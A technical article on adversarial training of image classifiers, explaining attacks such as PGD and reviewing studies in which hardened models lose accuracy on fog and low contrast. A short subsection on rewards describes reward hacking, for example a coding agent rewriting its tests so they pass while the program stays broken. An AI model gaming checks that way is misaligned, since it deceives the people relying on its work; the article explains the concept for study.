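# Adversarial training that makes models more vulnerable to other kinds of perturbation

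## Adversarial training, perturbation families and what counts as a new vulnerability

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, programs that assign an image a label such as "dog" or "7". The classifier is trained on altered images with their correct labels, so that alterations of that kind change its answers less often. Results vary for other kinds of alteration, and several studies found that adversarially trained classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on some of them, such as fog or low contrast in photographs.

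### Attacking and hardening a classifier

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label. Attackers apply the same calculus to the image. They keep the weights fixed, compute how the loss would respond to each pixel, and change the pixels slightly to raise the loss.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why this works. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave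 linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of this kind. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misread 89.4% of the attacked images. After training on a mixture of attacked and clean digits, a network of the same kind misread 17.9% of them.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such training as a min-max problem:

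minimise over θ:  E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for the change that the attacker adds. S is the set of changes the attacker can use, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If the loss stays low for the worst δ in S, no change in S fools the model. The formula does not cover changes outside S, which is where negative transfer occurs.

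Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted set:

x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel gets brighter, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that pulls the image back within the allowed limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that several small steps, clipped to the same overall limit, give better attacks than one large step.

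A four-pixel greyscale image can illustrate one step of PGD. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the two left pixels are at 200 and the two right pixels are at 0. The gradient is 4 at the top left, 1 at the top right, −2 at the bottom left and 2 at the bottom right. PGD uses only the signs of these values, so a step of size 2 moves the top-left pixel to 202, the bottom-left pixel to 198 and both right pixels to 2. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8, all four are still within bounds and the projection changes nothing. If the signs stay the same, every pixel reaches its limit on the fourth step, and the projection then cancels any further movement in that direction. Training then updates the weights using the final perturbed image and its original label, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated model.

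For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used these settings, with a limit of 8 and seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a twenty-step attack, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate. By comparison, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured 0.0% accuracy for an undefended network of the same design at half that limit.

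### Perturbation families

A perturbation family is a set of allowed changes to an input, defined by a rule and a size limit. It is the S in the formula. The commonest rules measure the change pixel by pixel, with one of three norms. An L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any pixel. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the change: square the individual changes, add them, take the root. An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. Applied to the four-pixel image, they give very different readings:

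| Change to the four-pixel image | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One pixel moves by 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The picture shifts one pixel to the right, with black filling the gap | 200 | 400 | 800 |

An L-infinity limit of 4 allows an attacker to move every pixel by 2 but not to move one pixel by 8, whereas an L1 limit of 8 allows either. The step that raises the loss fastest also depends on the norm. According to Tramèr and Boneh, an L-infinity attacker moves every pixel by the same amount, an L2 attacker moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and an L1 attacker moves only the pixel with the largest gradient. With the gradient above, moving every pixel by 2 raises the loss by roughly 18, while moving only the top-left pixel by 8, the same total change, raises it by roughly 32.

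The perturbation families differ more in real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Tramèr and Boneh allowed their L1 attacker a total change of 2,000, which is enough to move seven values from one end of the scale to the other but not enough to move all 3,072 by one unit. Their L-infinity attacker could change every value, but by at most 4 units each.

The last row of the table shows that all three norms are poor measures of what a person would notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible, but it greatly changes the pixel values wherever light meets dark. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, therefore defined a perturbation family by geometry. Their attacker could rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. Gradient-based search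 worked badly because it kept getting stuck, so they tried a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, which gave 775 versions of every image, and counted an image as misclassified if the model got any version wrong. The accuracy of an undefended model fell from 92.62% to 2.80%.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added elastic deformation, which warps an image by taking each pixel's value from a slightly displaced point. The displacements are smoothed so that neighbouring pixels shift by similar amounts, and the size limit applies to the displacements before smoothing.

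Common corruptions are changes to an image that no attacker has chosen. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test with 15 of them, each at five levels of severity. They cover noise, blur, weather such as snow, frost and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation, reduced contrast and JPEG compression. A program applies them to the test images without using the classifier, so the score is an average over corruptions, while adversarial accuracy reflects the worst change in the family for each image. A model can do well on the average and badly on the worst case, so anyone claiming harm has to specify which of the two they mean.

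### Improvement, no change and negative transfer

Suppose researchers harden a model against family A and then test it on family B. The accuracies below are invented. "Undefended" refers to a model with the same architecture, trained on the same data without the hardening step.

| Model (invented figures) | Clean images | Family A | Family B | Outcome on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 2% | 60% | baseline |
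| Hardened against A, example 1 | 88% | 50% | 68% | improvement |
| Hardened against A, example 2 | 88% | 50% | 60% | no change |
| Hardened against A, example 3 | 88% | 50% | 45% | negative transfer |

Only the drop from 60% to 45% is a new vulnerability. In the "no change" row, the hardening neither improved nor reduced robustness to B.

Studies have found that adversarial training can improve robustness to other kinds of perturbation, leave it unchanged or reduce it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, except one trained on L1 attacks, handled common corruptions somewhat better than the standard model, though it states that there is no reason in principle to expect this. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) found its adversarially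 trained models no more robust to common perturbations than the standard one, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), adversarial training further reduced performance on natural perturbations. These findings can all be right, since each holds for particular perturbation families, data and networks.

The right baseline for judging whether hardening against A has made a model more vulnerable to B is an undefended model's accuracy on B. Comparing the hardened model's accuracy on B with its accuracy on A, or with the accuracy of a model hardened against B, makes a lack of protection look like damage. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST model, hardened against L-infinity changes, scored 11.3% under L2 attacks, while a model trained on L1 attacks scored 50.6%. The undefended model scored 8.5%, so the hardening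 did not lower accuracy under L2 attacks and may have raised it slightly.

Testing at a single size limit can also mislead, because it may miss harm that appears at another. Kang and colleagues recommend testing each family over a range of sizes, from changes so small that training against them barely affects clean accuracy to changes large enough to greatly reduce accuracy or confuse people.

### The cost in clean accuracy

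Even with the right baseline, the comparison is seldom straightforward, because hardening usually also makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 184 hardened models on such images with undefended accuracies for the same or a related architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. About half of the matches were approximate; with exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at the limit of 8, far better than the 2017 figures. Bunzel criticizes robustness papers for rarely reporting the undefended accuracy.

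Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offer a reason for the loss of clean accuracy. In their toy problem, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that combines the weak features is more than 99% accurate, but a small L-infinity change can push all of them towards the wrong label at once. They prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under that attack, while one that relies only on the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Making a classifier robust on this problem therefore means discarding features that are useful on clean data. With few training examples, however, they found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST.

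This matters for family B because a model that has become worse at everything will tend to be worse on B as well. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the undefended model scored 92.62% on clean images and 60.93% under random rotations and shifts, a drop of about 32 points. The L-infinity-hardened model scored 80.21% and 58.33%, a drop of about 22 points. Its lower accuracy under rotations and shifts is negative transfer by the definition above, and final accuracy is what matters when choosing which model to deploy. But the size of the drop is the relevant measure of whether hardening made the model more sensitive to rotation, and by that measure the hardened model did better.

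Hendrycks and Dietterich provide a measure for the second purpose. Their relative corruption error subtracts a model's clean error from its error on corrupted images, then divides by the same difference for AlexNet, an early neural network used as the baseline. This measure can also mislead, because a model that is already bad on clean images has less accuracy left to lose. It is safest to report the clean figure beside the raw one, and to give most weight to cases where the accuracy loss on B far exceeds the loss on clean images.

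Engstrom and colleagues found one such case on MNIST. L-infinity adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than a point (99.31% to 98.65%), but accuracy under the worst rotation and shift fell from 26.02% to 1.20%, a drop that a general decline in accuracy cannot explain. Detecting it depended on a thorough grid search. When they used the gradient to search for bad rotations instead, which is a weaker attack, the adversarially trained model scored 81.23% and the undefended one 79.84%, so the training would have appeared to improve robustness slightly.

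### Rewards and exploits

The same question arises for systems that learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions (in a language model, the next piece of text), using a reward function that scores the results. The score only approximates what the designers want. For example, a coding agent that earns reward whenever its tests pass may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. A behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task is called a reward exploit, and using one is called reward hacking. Training a policy away from one exploit is loosely like hardening a classifier against one perturbation family. The analogue of negative transfer is exploit displacement, in which the policy then uses some other exploit more often than a comparable policy without that training.

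## Corruption benchmarks: better on noise, worse on fog and contrast

Much of the evidence on fog and low contrast comes from two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from their 15 corruptions. ImageNet-C applies the corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C applies them to CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained classifiers often do better on some corruptions and worse on others. The overall effect varies between studies, but losses on fog and contrast recur across both datasets and several network designs.

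### How the benchmarks work

The noise corruptions are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and the blurs are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. Brightness belongs to the weather group and elastic distortion to the digital group. Each corruption has five severities, so every test image has 75 corrupted versions. The fog is a computer-generated cloud pattern that varies between images. Reduced contrast brings the light and dark parts of an image closer to the same grey. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one spare corruption for each group and discourage researchers from training on the corruptions used in the test.

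The simplest summary score takes a model's average accuracy over the five severities of each corruption, then averages over the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer a ratio. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

corruption error(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for a baseline model]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of these ratios over all corruptions, written as a percentage. Any model can replace AlexNet as the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, and it also makes a few extra errors count heavily on corruptions the baseline handles well.

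### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of CIFAR-10 model: an undefended network, the network Mądry and colleagues released that was adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, and networks trained on images with Gaussian noise.

They had a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help against noise. Suppose that all of a model's errors near some image lie beyond a flat boundary, as they would for a linear model. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The L2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

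d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33 and d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies much farther off, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. So even a 1% error rate in noise implies a misclassified image very close to the original, and a model cannot push its nearest errors away without also making fewer errors in noise. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but the distances that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the formula. The argument concerns random noise and gives no reason to expect any gain on fog or contrast.

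Their scores below for the undefended and adversarially trained networks are averaged over the five severities. The list has speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost.

| Corruption | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
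| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
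| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

Adversarial training raised the network's average accuracy across the 15 corruptions (bottom row) but lowered its accuracy on seven of them. Fog and contrast were among the three easiest corruptions for the undefended network and among the three hardest for the adversarially trained one. The average still rose because the undefended network was weak on many of the benchmark's corruptions and had much to gain on them. The average is the wrong measure for a camera used outdoors in mist, which may never encounter shot noise or pixelation.

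Training on random noise had a similar effect, so the harm does not require adversarial examples. The network trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 averaged 81.2% but scored 71.5% on fog and 58.9% on contrast. With noise of up to 0.4, its contrast score fell to 41.5%. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute the harm to spatial frequency, because fog and contrast mostly alter the gradual changes across an image.

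### How much of the loss is general

The undefended network was about 95% accurate on clean images. Yin and colleagues measured 87.25% for the adversarially trained network, and their corruption scores for it match those of Ford and colleagues almost exactly. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on clean images by about 8 points. The scores by severity make it possible to separate this drop from a weakness to particular corruptions.

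| Severity | Contrast, undefended | Contrast, adversarially trained | Gap | Fog, undefended | Fog, adversarially trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.73% | 86.65% | 8.08 | 94.90% | 86.75% | 8.15 |
| 2 | 94.22% | 84.59% | 9.63 | 94.75% | 84.65% | 10.10 |
| 3 | 93.67% | 82.09% | 11.58 | 93.98% | 79.16% | 14.82 |
| 4 | 92.51% | 76.40% | 16.11 | 91.69% | 68.41% | 23.28 |
| 5 | 85.66% | 55.29% | 30.37 | 76.58% | 44.17% | 32.41 |

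At the lowest severity, the gap is about 8 points for both corruptions, and the lower clean accuracy explains essentially all of it. At the highest severity of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, a loss of just over 30 points. Subtracting 8 points for the general decline leaves 22. A proportional correction gives a similar result. The adversarially trained network kept about 92% of the undefended network's clean accuracy, and 92% of 85.66% is about 79%, more than 23 points above the 55.29% it scored. On either calculation, the general decline explains roughly a quarter of the loss.

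The same correction changes how to interpret the smaller losses. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than 8 points on snow, motion blur, defocus blur, elastic distortion and brightness. This is negative transfer, but the corruptions themselves hurt the adversarially trained network less than they hurt the undefended one. Fog and contrast were the only corruptions on which adversarial training lowered accuracy more than it did on clean images.

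The result for contrast, however, depends on which undefended network serves as the baseline, so conclusions about it should not rest on one pair of models. Yin and colleagues compared the same adversarially trained model with another undefended network of the same design. That network scored 96.26% on clean images and 89.97% on fog, close to its counterpart in the earlier study, but only 82.25% on contrast, about ten points lower. Against this baseline, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 5 points on contrast, 9 on clean images and 17 on fog. A general decline could therefore explain the entire average loss on contrast, but the loss on fog is still far larger than the loss on clean images.

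Yin and colleagues' data also show that the choice of summary score can change whether adversarial training appears to help. It raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%, but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108, with the undefended network as the baseline. The error rate on fog rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.73, while the error rate on shot noise fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. The loss and the gain nearly cancel in percentage points, but the loss counts more than three times as much in the mCE. The mCE can also exaggerate harm. The ratio for brightness is 2.55, although the network lost no more accuracy there than on clean images.

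### Smaller size limits

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, dispute the view that adversarial training does little for corruption robustness. They point out that earlier studies used publicly available adversarially trained models and never adjusted the limit on perturbation size used in training. They themselves trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a range of limits. With the usual L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below the undefended model's 74.5%. With a limit of 1, it was 82.7%, and clean accuracy dropped only from the undefended model's 95.1% to 93.3%. The best ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks alone reached 83.4% on corruptions and 93.6% on clean images.

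The L2 limit for that network was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size would move each value by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Kireev and colleagues list results for every corruption at each limit, and a selection of them shows two opposite trends.

| L2 limit in training | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
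|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 47.1% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 93.2% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 93.0% | 80.8% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 92.0% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 79.0% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

As the L2 perturbation limit used in training increases, average accuracy across the corruptions rises to a peak and then falls. Accuracy on fog and contrast starts falling at the smallest limit tested and keeps falling, so models do best on these two corruptions without L2 adversarial training.

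A study that set out to defend adversarial training thus provides the best evidence that the training specifically harms accuracy on fog and contrast. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on clean images, 11.0 on fog and 12.9 on contrast. A general decline could explain about an eighth of the fog and contrast losses, compared with about half of the average losses that Ford and colleagues measured on those corruptions. Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the losses, because they grow steadily with the limit. When Kireev and colleagues trained models with a related method using three random seeds, the average corruption score had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

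They also state that L2 training improved accuracy in all four groups of corruptions. That is clear for noise, blur and digital effects but doubtful for weather, where their separate scores for snow, frost, fog and brightness average 86.3% for the undefended network and 85.8% for the adversarially trained one. In the digital group, large gains on pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion outweigh the loss on contrast, so a group average can hide a loss just as an average over the whole benchmark can.

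AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, nearly avoided the loss on fog. It uses separate normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, for attacked and clean training images. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, it scored 88.2% on fog, against 88.5% for the undefended network, and averaged 82.9% over all corruptions. Accuracy on contrast still fell, from 76.4% to 68.6%. The way a network combines attacked and clean images in training therefore affects how much accuracy it loses, at least on fog.

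### Larger images and tuned noise

The losses were far greater on ImageNet-C. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested models that other researchers had adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks. A ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast, though the adversarially trained version also had an extra denoising layer, which may account for some of the drop. A ResNet-50 had similar drops, from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on contrast. Its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 75.2% to 60.5%, but a proportional loss on fog would have left it at about 37%, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain most of the drop to 5.8%.

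The damage was visible in the average for both networks, which fell by about ten points, partly because accuracy on noise did not improve as it had on CIFAR-10. On Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 fell from 29.3% to 20.5%, and the ResNet-152 stayed at about 35%. Rusak and colleagues found a better example of a misleading average in an AlexNet hardened against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on most images. Its average accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.2%, and its accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 11.4% to 20.1%, but its accuracy on fog fell from 18.1% to 4.3%.

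Handwritten digits are another exception to the gains on noise. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which was 98.4% accurate on clean images, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate and the ordinary one 96.9%. With pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to apply a threshold that turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This cancels small changes to pixels and violates the assumption behind the formula for the distance to the nearest error.

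Rusak and colleagues proposed training on random noise of carefully tuned strength. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. At the best strength, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39% to 49%, but accuracy on fog fell from 46% to 44% and accuracy on contrast stayed at 39%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, which was trained to cause as many classification errors as possible but had to generate the noise for each pixel independently. This version averaged 51%, with 44% on fog and 43% on contrast, so training against an adversary does not always harm robustness to contrast.

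The two noise-trained models avoided most of the damage but gained much less protection from attack than the adversarially trained one. Under a small L-infinity attack, the undefended ResNet-50 was 18.1% accurate, the noise-trained models 28.1% and 28.6%, and the adversarially trained model 58.5%.

The file format may also make the noise-trained models look better on fog than they are. The public ImageNet-C files are compressed JPEGs, and Ford and colleagues found that this unintended second corruption affects the results. They trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it with the corruptions applied directly, without saving compressed files. Its accuracy on fog was 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for an undefended network, and its accuracy on contrast was 39.0%, compared with 45.2%. On the compressed files, the two networks' averages over the five severities differ by less than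 0.3 points for both corruptions. Rusak and colleagues used the compressed files, so their two-point loss on fog may understate the harm from noise training. Compression is less likely to explain the 40-point losses of the adversarially trained networks, because it narrowed the gap in Ford and colleagues' test.

CIFAR-10-C has no such compression, and even noise training with clean images mixed in reduced accuracy on its fog and contrast images. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with noise on half of its images. It averaged 85.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks alone, but scored only 78.7% on fog and 66.3% on contrast, each about ten points below the undefended network. With noise on every image, those two scores fell to 71.5% and 58.4%.

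### Vision transformers

All of these results come from convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, and the models in the 2019 results are far behind current ones. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, have since become common. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Further training on blurred images improved its accuracy on new blurred images, and more severe blur in training produced larger gains. Training on one family of corruptions neither improved nor reduced accuracy on others.

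This result differs from the losses Ford and colleagues found after noise training on CIFAR-10. Although the title includes the word "adversarial", the training images had ordinary blur or noise, with no search for the change that would most increase the model's error. The experiment is therefore comparable to noise training and does not show whether a transformer trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks would lose accuracy on fog and contrast.

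## Frequency experiments that test why fog and contrast get worse

Noise alters each pixel independently, while fog and reduced contrast alter whole regions at once. Yin and colleagues use this difference to explain the benchmark losses. They hypothesise that adversarial training and noise training both make a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns of light and dark. This would make the network more robust to noise, which mostly corrupts the detail, and less robust to fog and low contrast, which disturb the broad patterns. They tested the idea in several ways, and one of their experiments contradicts a simple version of it.

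### An image as a sum of waves

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. The frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. A row of four pixels is enough to show the principle:

| Pattern | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
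| Slow wave (one cycle) | +20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Fast wave (two cycles) | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| Sum: the row itself | 125 | 95 | 85 | 95 |

Photographs work the same way in two dimensions. The slowest waves set the overall brightness and its gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and the fastest carry texture and sharp edges. An image's spectrum is the strength of each of its waves. In natural photographs, most of the strength is in the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues call a corruption "high-frequency" or "low-frequency" in comparison with the spectrum of natural photographs, so a corruption that affects all frequencies equally can count as high-frequency.

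Classifiers can use both low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with most of the frequencies removed. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the images looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy stayed above 30%. When only high frequencies were left, as fine detail that people can barely see, accuracy was above 50%. Training could therefore change which frequencies a network relies on without making it useless.

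### Matching corruptions to weaknesses

To measure the spectrum of a corruption, Yin and colleagues subtracted each CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted copy and averaged the strength of each frequency in these differences across images. Gaussian noise was spread evenly over all frequencies. Many of the blurs changed fine, high-frequency detail, while fog and contrast mostly changed low frequencies.

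Halving the contrast of the four-pixel row moves every value halfway towards the average of 100, so the slow wave loses 10 units of height and the fast wave loses only 2.5. Reducing contrast therefore changes an image most at the frequencies where the image is strongest, which in photographs are the low ones.

They then measured how sensitive different networks were to each frequency. They added a single wave to an image X:

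X′ = X + r · v · U

Here U is a wave pattern with a Euclidean length of 1, v sets its size, and r is +1 or −1 at random. On CIFAR-10 they set v to 4 and added the pattern to each colour channel separately. This changes a typical pixel by about 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the L-infinity limit of 8 used in adversarial training. They measured the error rate on 1,000 test images for each wave and plotted the results as a heat map with one cell per wave.

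The undefended network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both greatly reduced errors at the higher frequencies, but they also shrank the small region of low error around the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues call this loss subtle but distinct. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet when they compared an undefended network with a noise-trained one. That comparison did not include an adversarially trained network, so the ImageNet results support the explanation for noise training and extend to adversarial training only by analogy.

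Single waves are artificial, so they also tested random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. They filtered the noise, rescaled it to a norm of 8 and added it to CIFAR-10 images. The narrowest low-frequency band, with a width of 3, kept 9 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel (the constant one and those with at most one cycle across the image in either direction). With this noise, the undefended network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better than the undefended network.

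The result at width 3 is negative transfer, but the error ratio is weaker evidence than it looks for the adversarially trained network. On clean images, the undefended network's error rate was 3.7%, already less than a third of the adversarially trained network's 12.8%, so a ratio below one half could come from the latter's lower clean accuracy alone. The noise-trained network's clean error rate was 6.3%, so the undefended network made about 60% as many errors on clean images and less than half as many under the slow noise, which clearly widened the relative gap.

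### Filters in front of the network

The heat-map and band-limited noise experiments vary the frequency of the test images, but the networks being compared differ in much more than their use of frequencies. Yin and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by filtering a network's input images during both training and testing. A low-pass filter removes the fast waves, so the network can use only the slow ones, while a high-pass filter removes the slowest. None of the filtered networks had adversarial or noise training.

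| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% |
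| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter had the same pattern of effects as adversarial training. Accuracy rose on shot noise and glass blur, but fell on fog and contrast by at least twice as much as on clean images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 17 points on fog and 5 points on clean images. Forcing a network to rely on low frequencies is therefore enough to reduce its accuracy on fog and contrast.

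The high-pass results on ImageNet are the best evidence in the study. The filter lowered accuracy on clean images by about a point but raised it by 7 points on fog and 5 on contrast, so a general change in quality cannot explain the gain. The filter kept a square 223 frequency components wide out of 224, removing less than 1% of the components. Those removed included the one that sets average brightness, so part of the gain may come from cancelling fog's effect on average brightness. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though by only 2 points on fog compared with 14 on shot noise.

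Yin and colleagues' last comparison put all the corruptions on one scale. If C(X) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps only the higher frequencies, the high-frequency share of a corruption is

share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

For the four-pixel row at half contrast, the fast wave contributes 25 of the 225 units of squared change, or 11%. The researchers computed this high-frequency share for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C and plotted it against the change in accuracy relative to the undefended network. With adversarial training, noise training and the low-pass filter, accuracy gains tended to rise with the share, and accuracy fell on the corruptions with the smallest shares. With the high-pass filter, gains tended to shrink as the share rose. AutoAugment, a varied mix of image transformations, improved accuracy on nearly all corruptions.

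This plot shows only a correlation. Few of the 15 corruptions are low-frequency, and the corruptions differ in severity and in how they change a picture as well as in their spectra.

### The fog-noise counterexample

If a network fails in fog because it is sensitive to low frequencies, training it on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", which has the same average spectrum as the fog corruption. To make it, they measured the typical strength of each wave in the corruption, then added the waves with random weights that matched those strengths. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise and tested it on images with the actual fog corruption.

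| Fog severity | Undefended | Trained on fog noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.06% | 90.90% | −5.16 |
| 2 | 94.84% | 87.26% | −7.58 |
| 3 | 93.95% | 81.20% | −12.75 |
| 4 | 90.72% | 71.75% | −18.97 |
| 5 | 74.29% | 46.26% | −28.03 |

The training lowered accuracy at every severity, and the loss grew from 5 points in the lightest fog to 28 in the heaviest. A general decline of about 5 points would not explain most of the loss in the heaviest fog. Yet the training had worked as intended on single waves. The heat map showed that the trained network was more resistant to low-frequency patterns than the undefended one.

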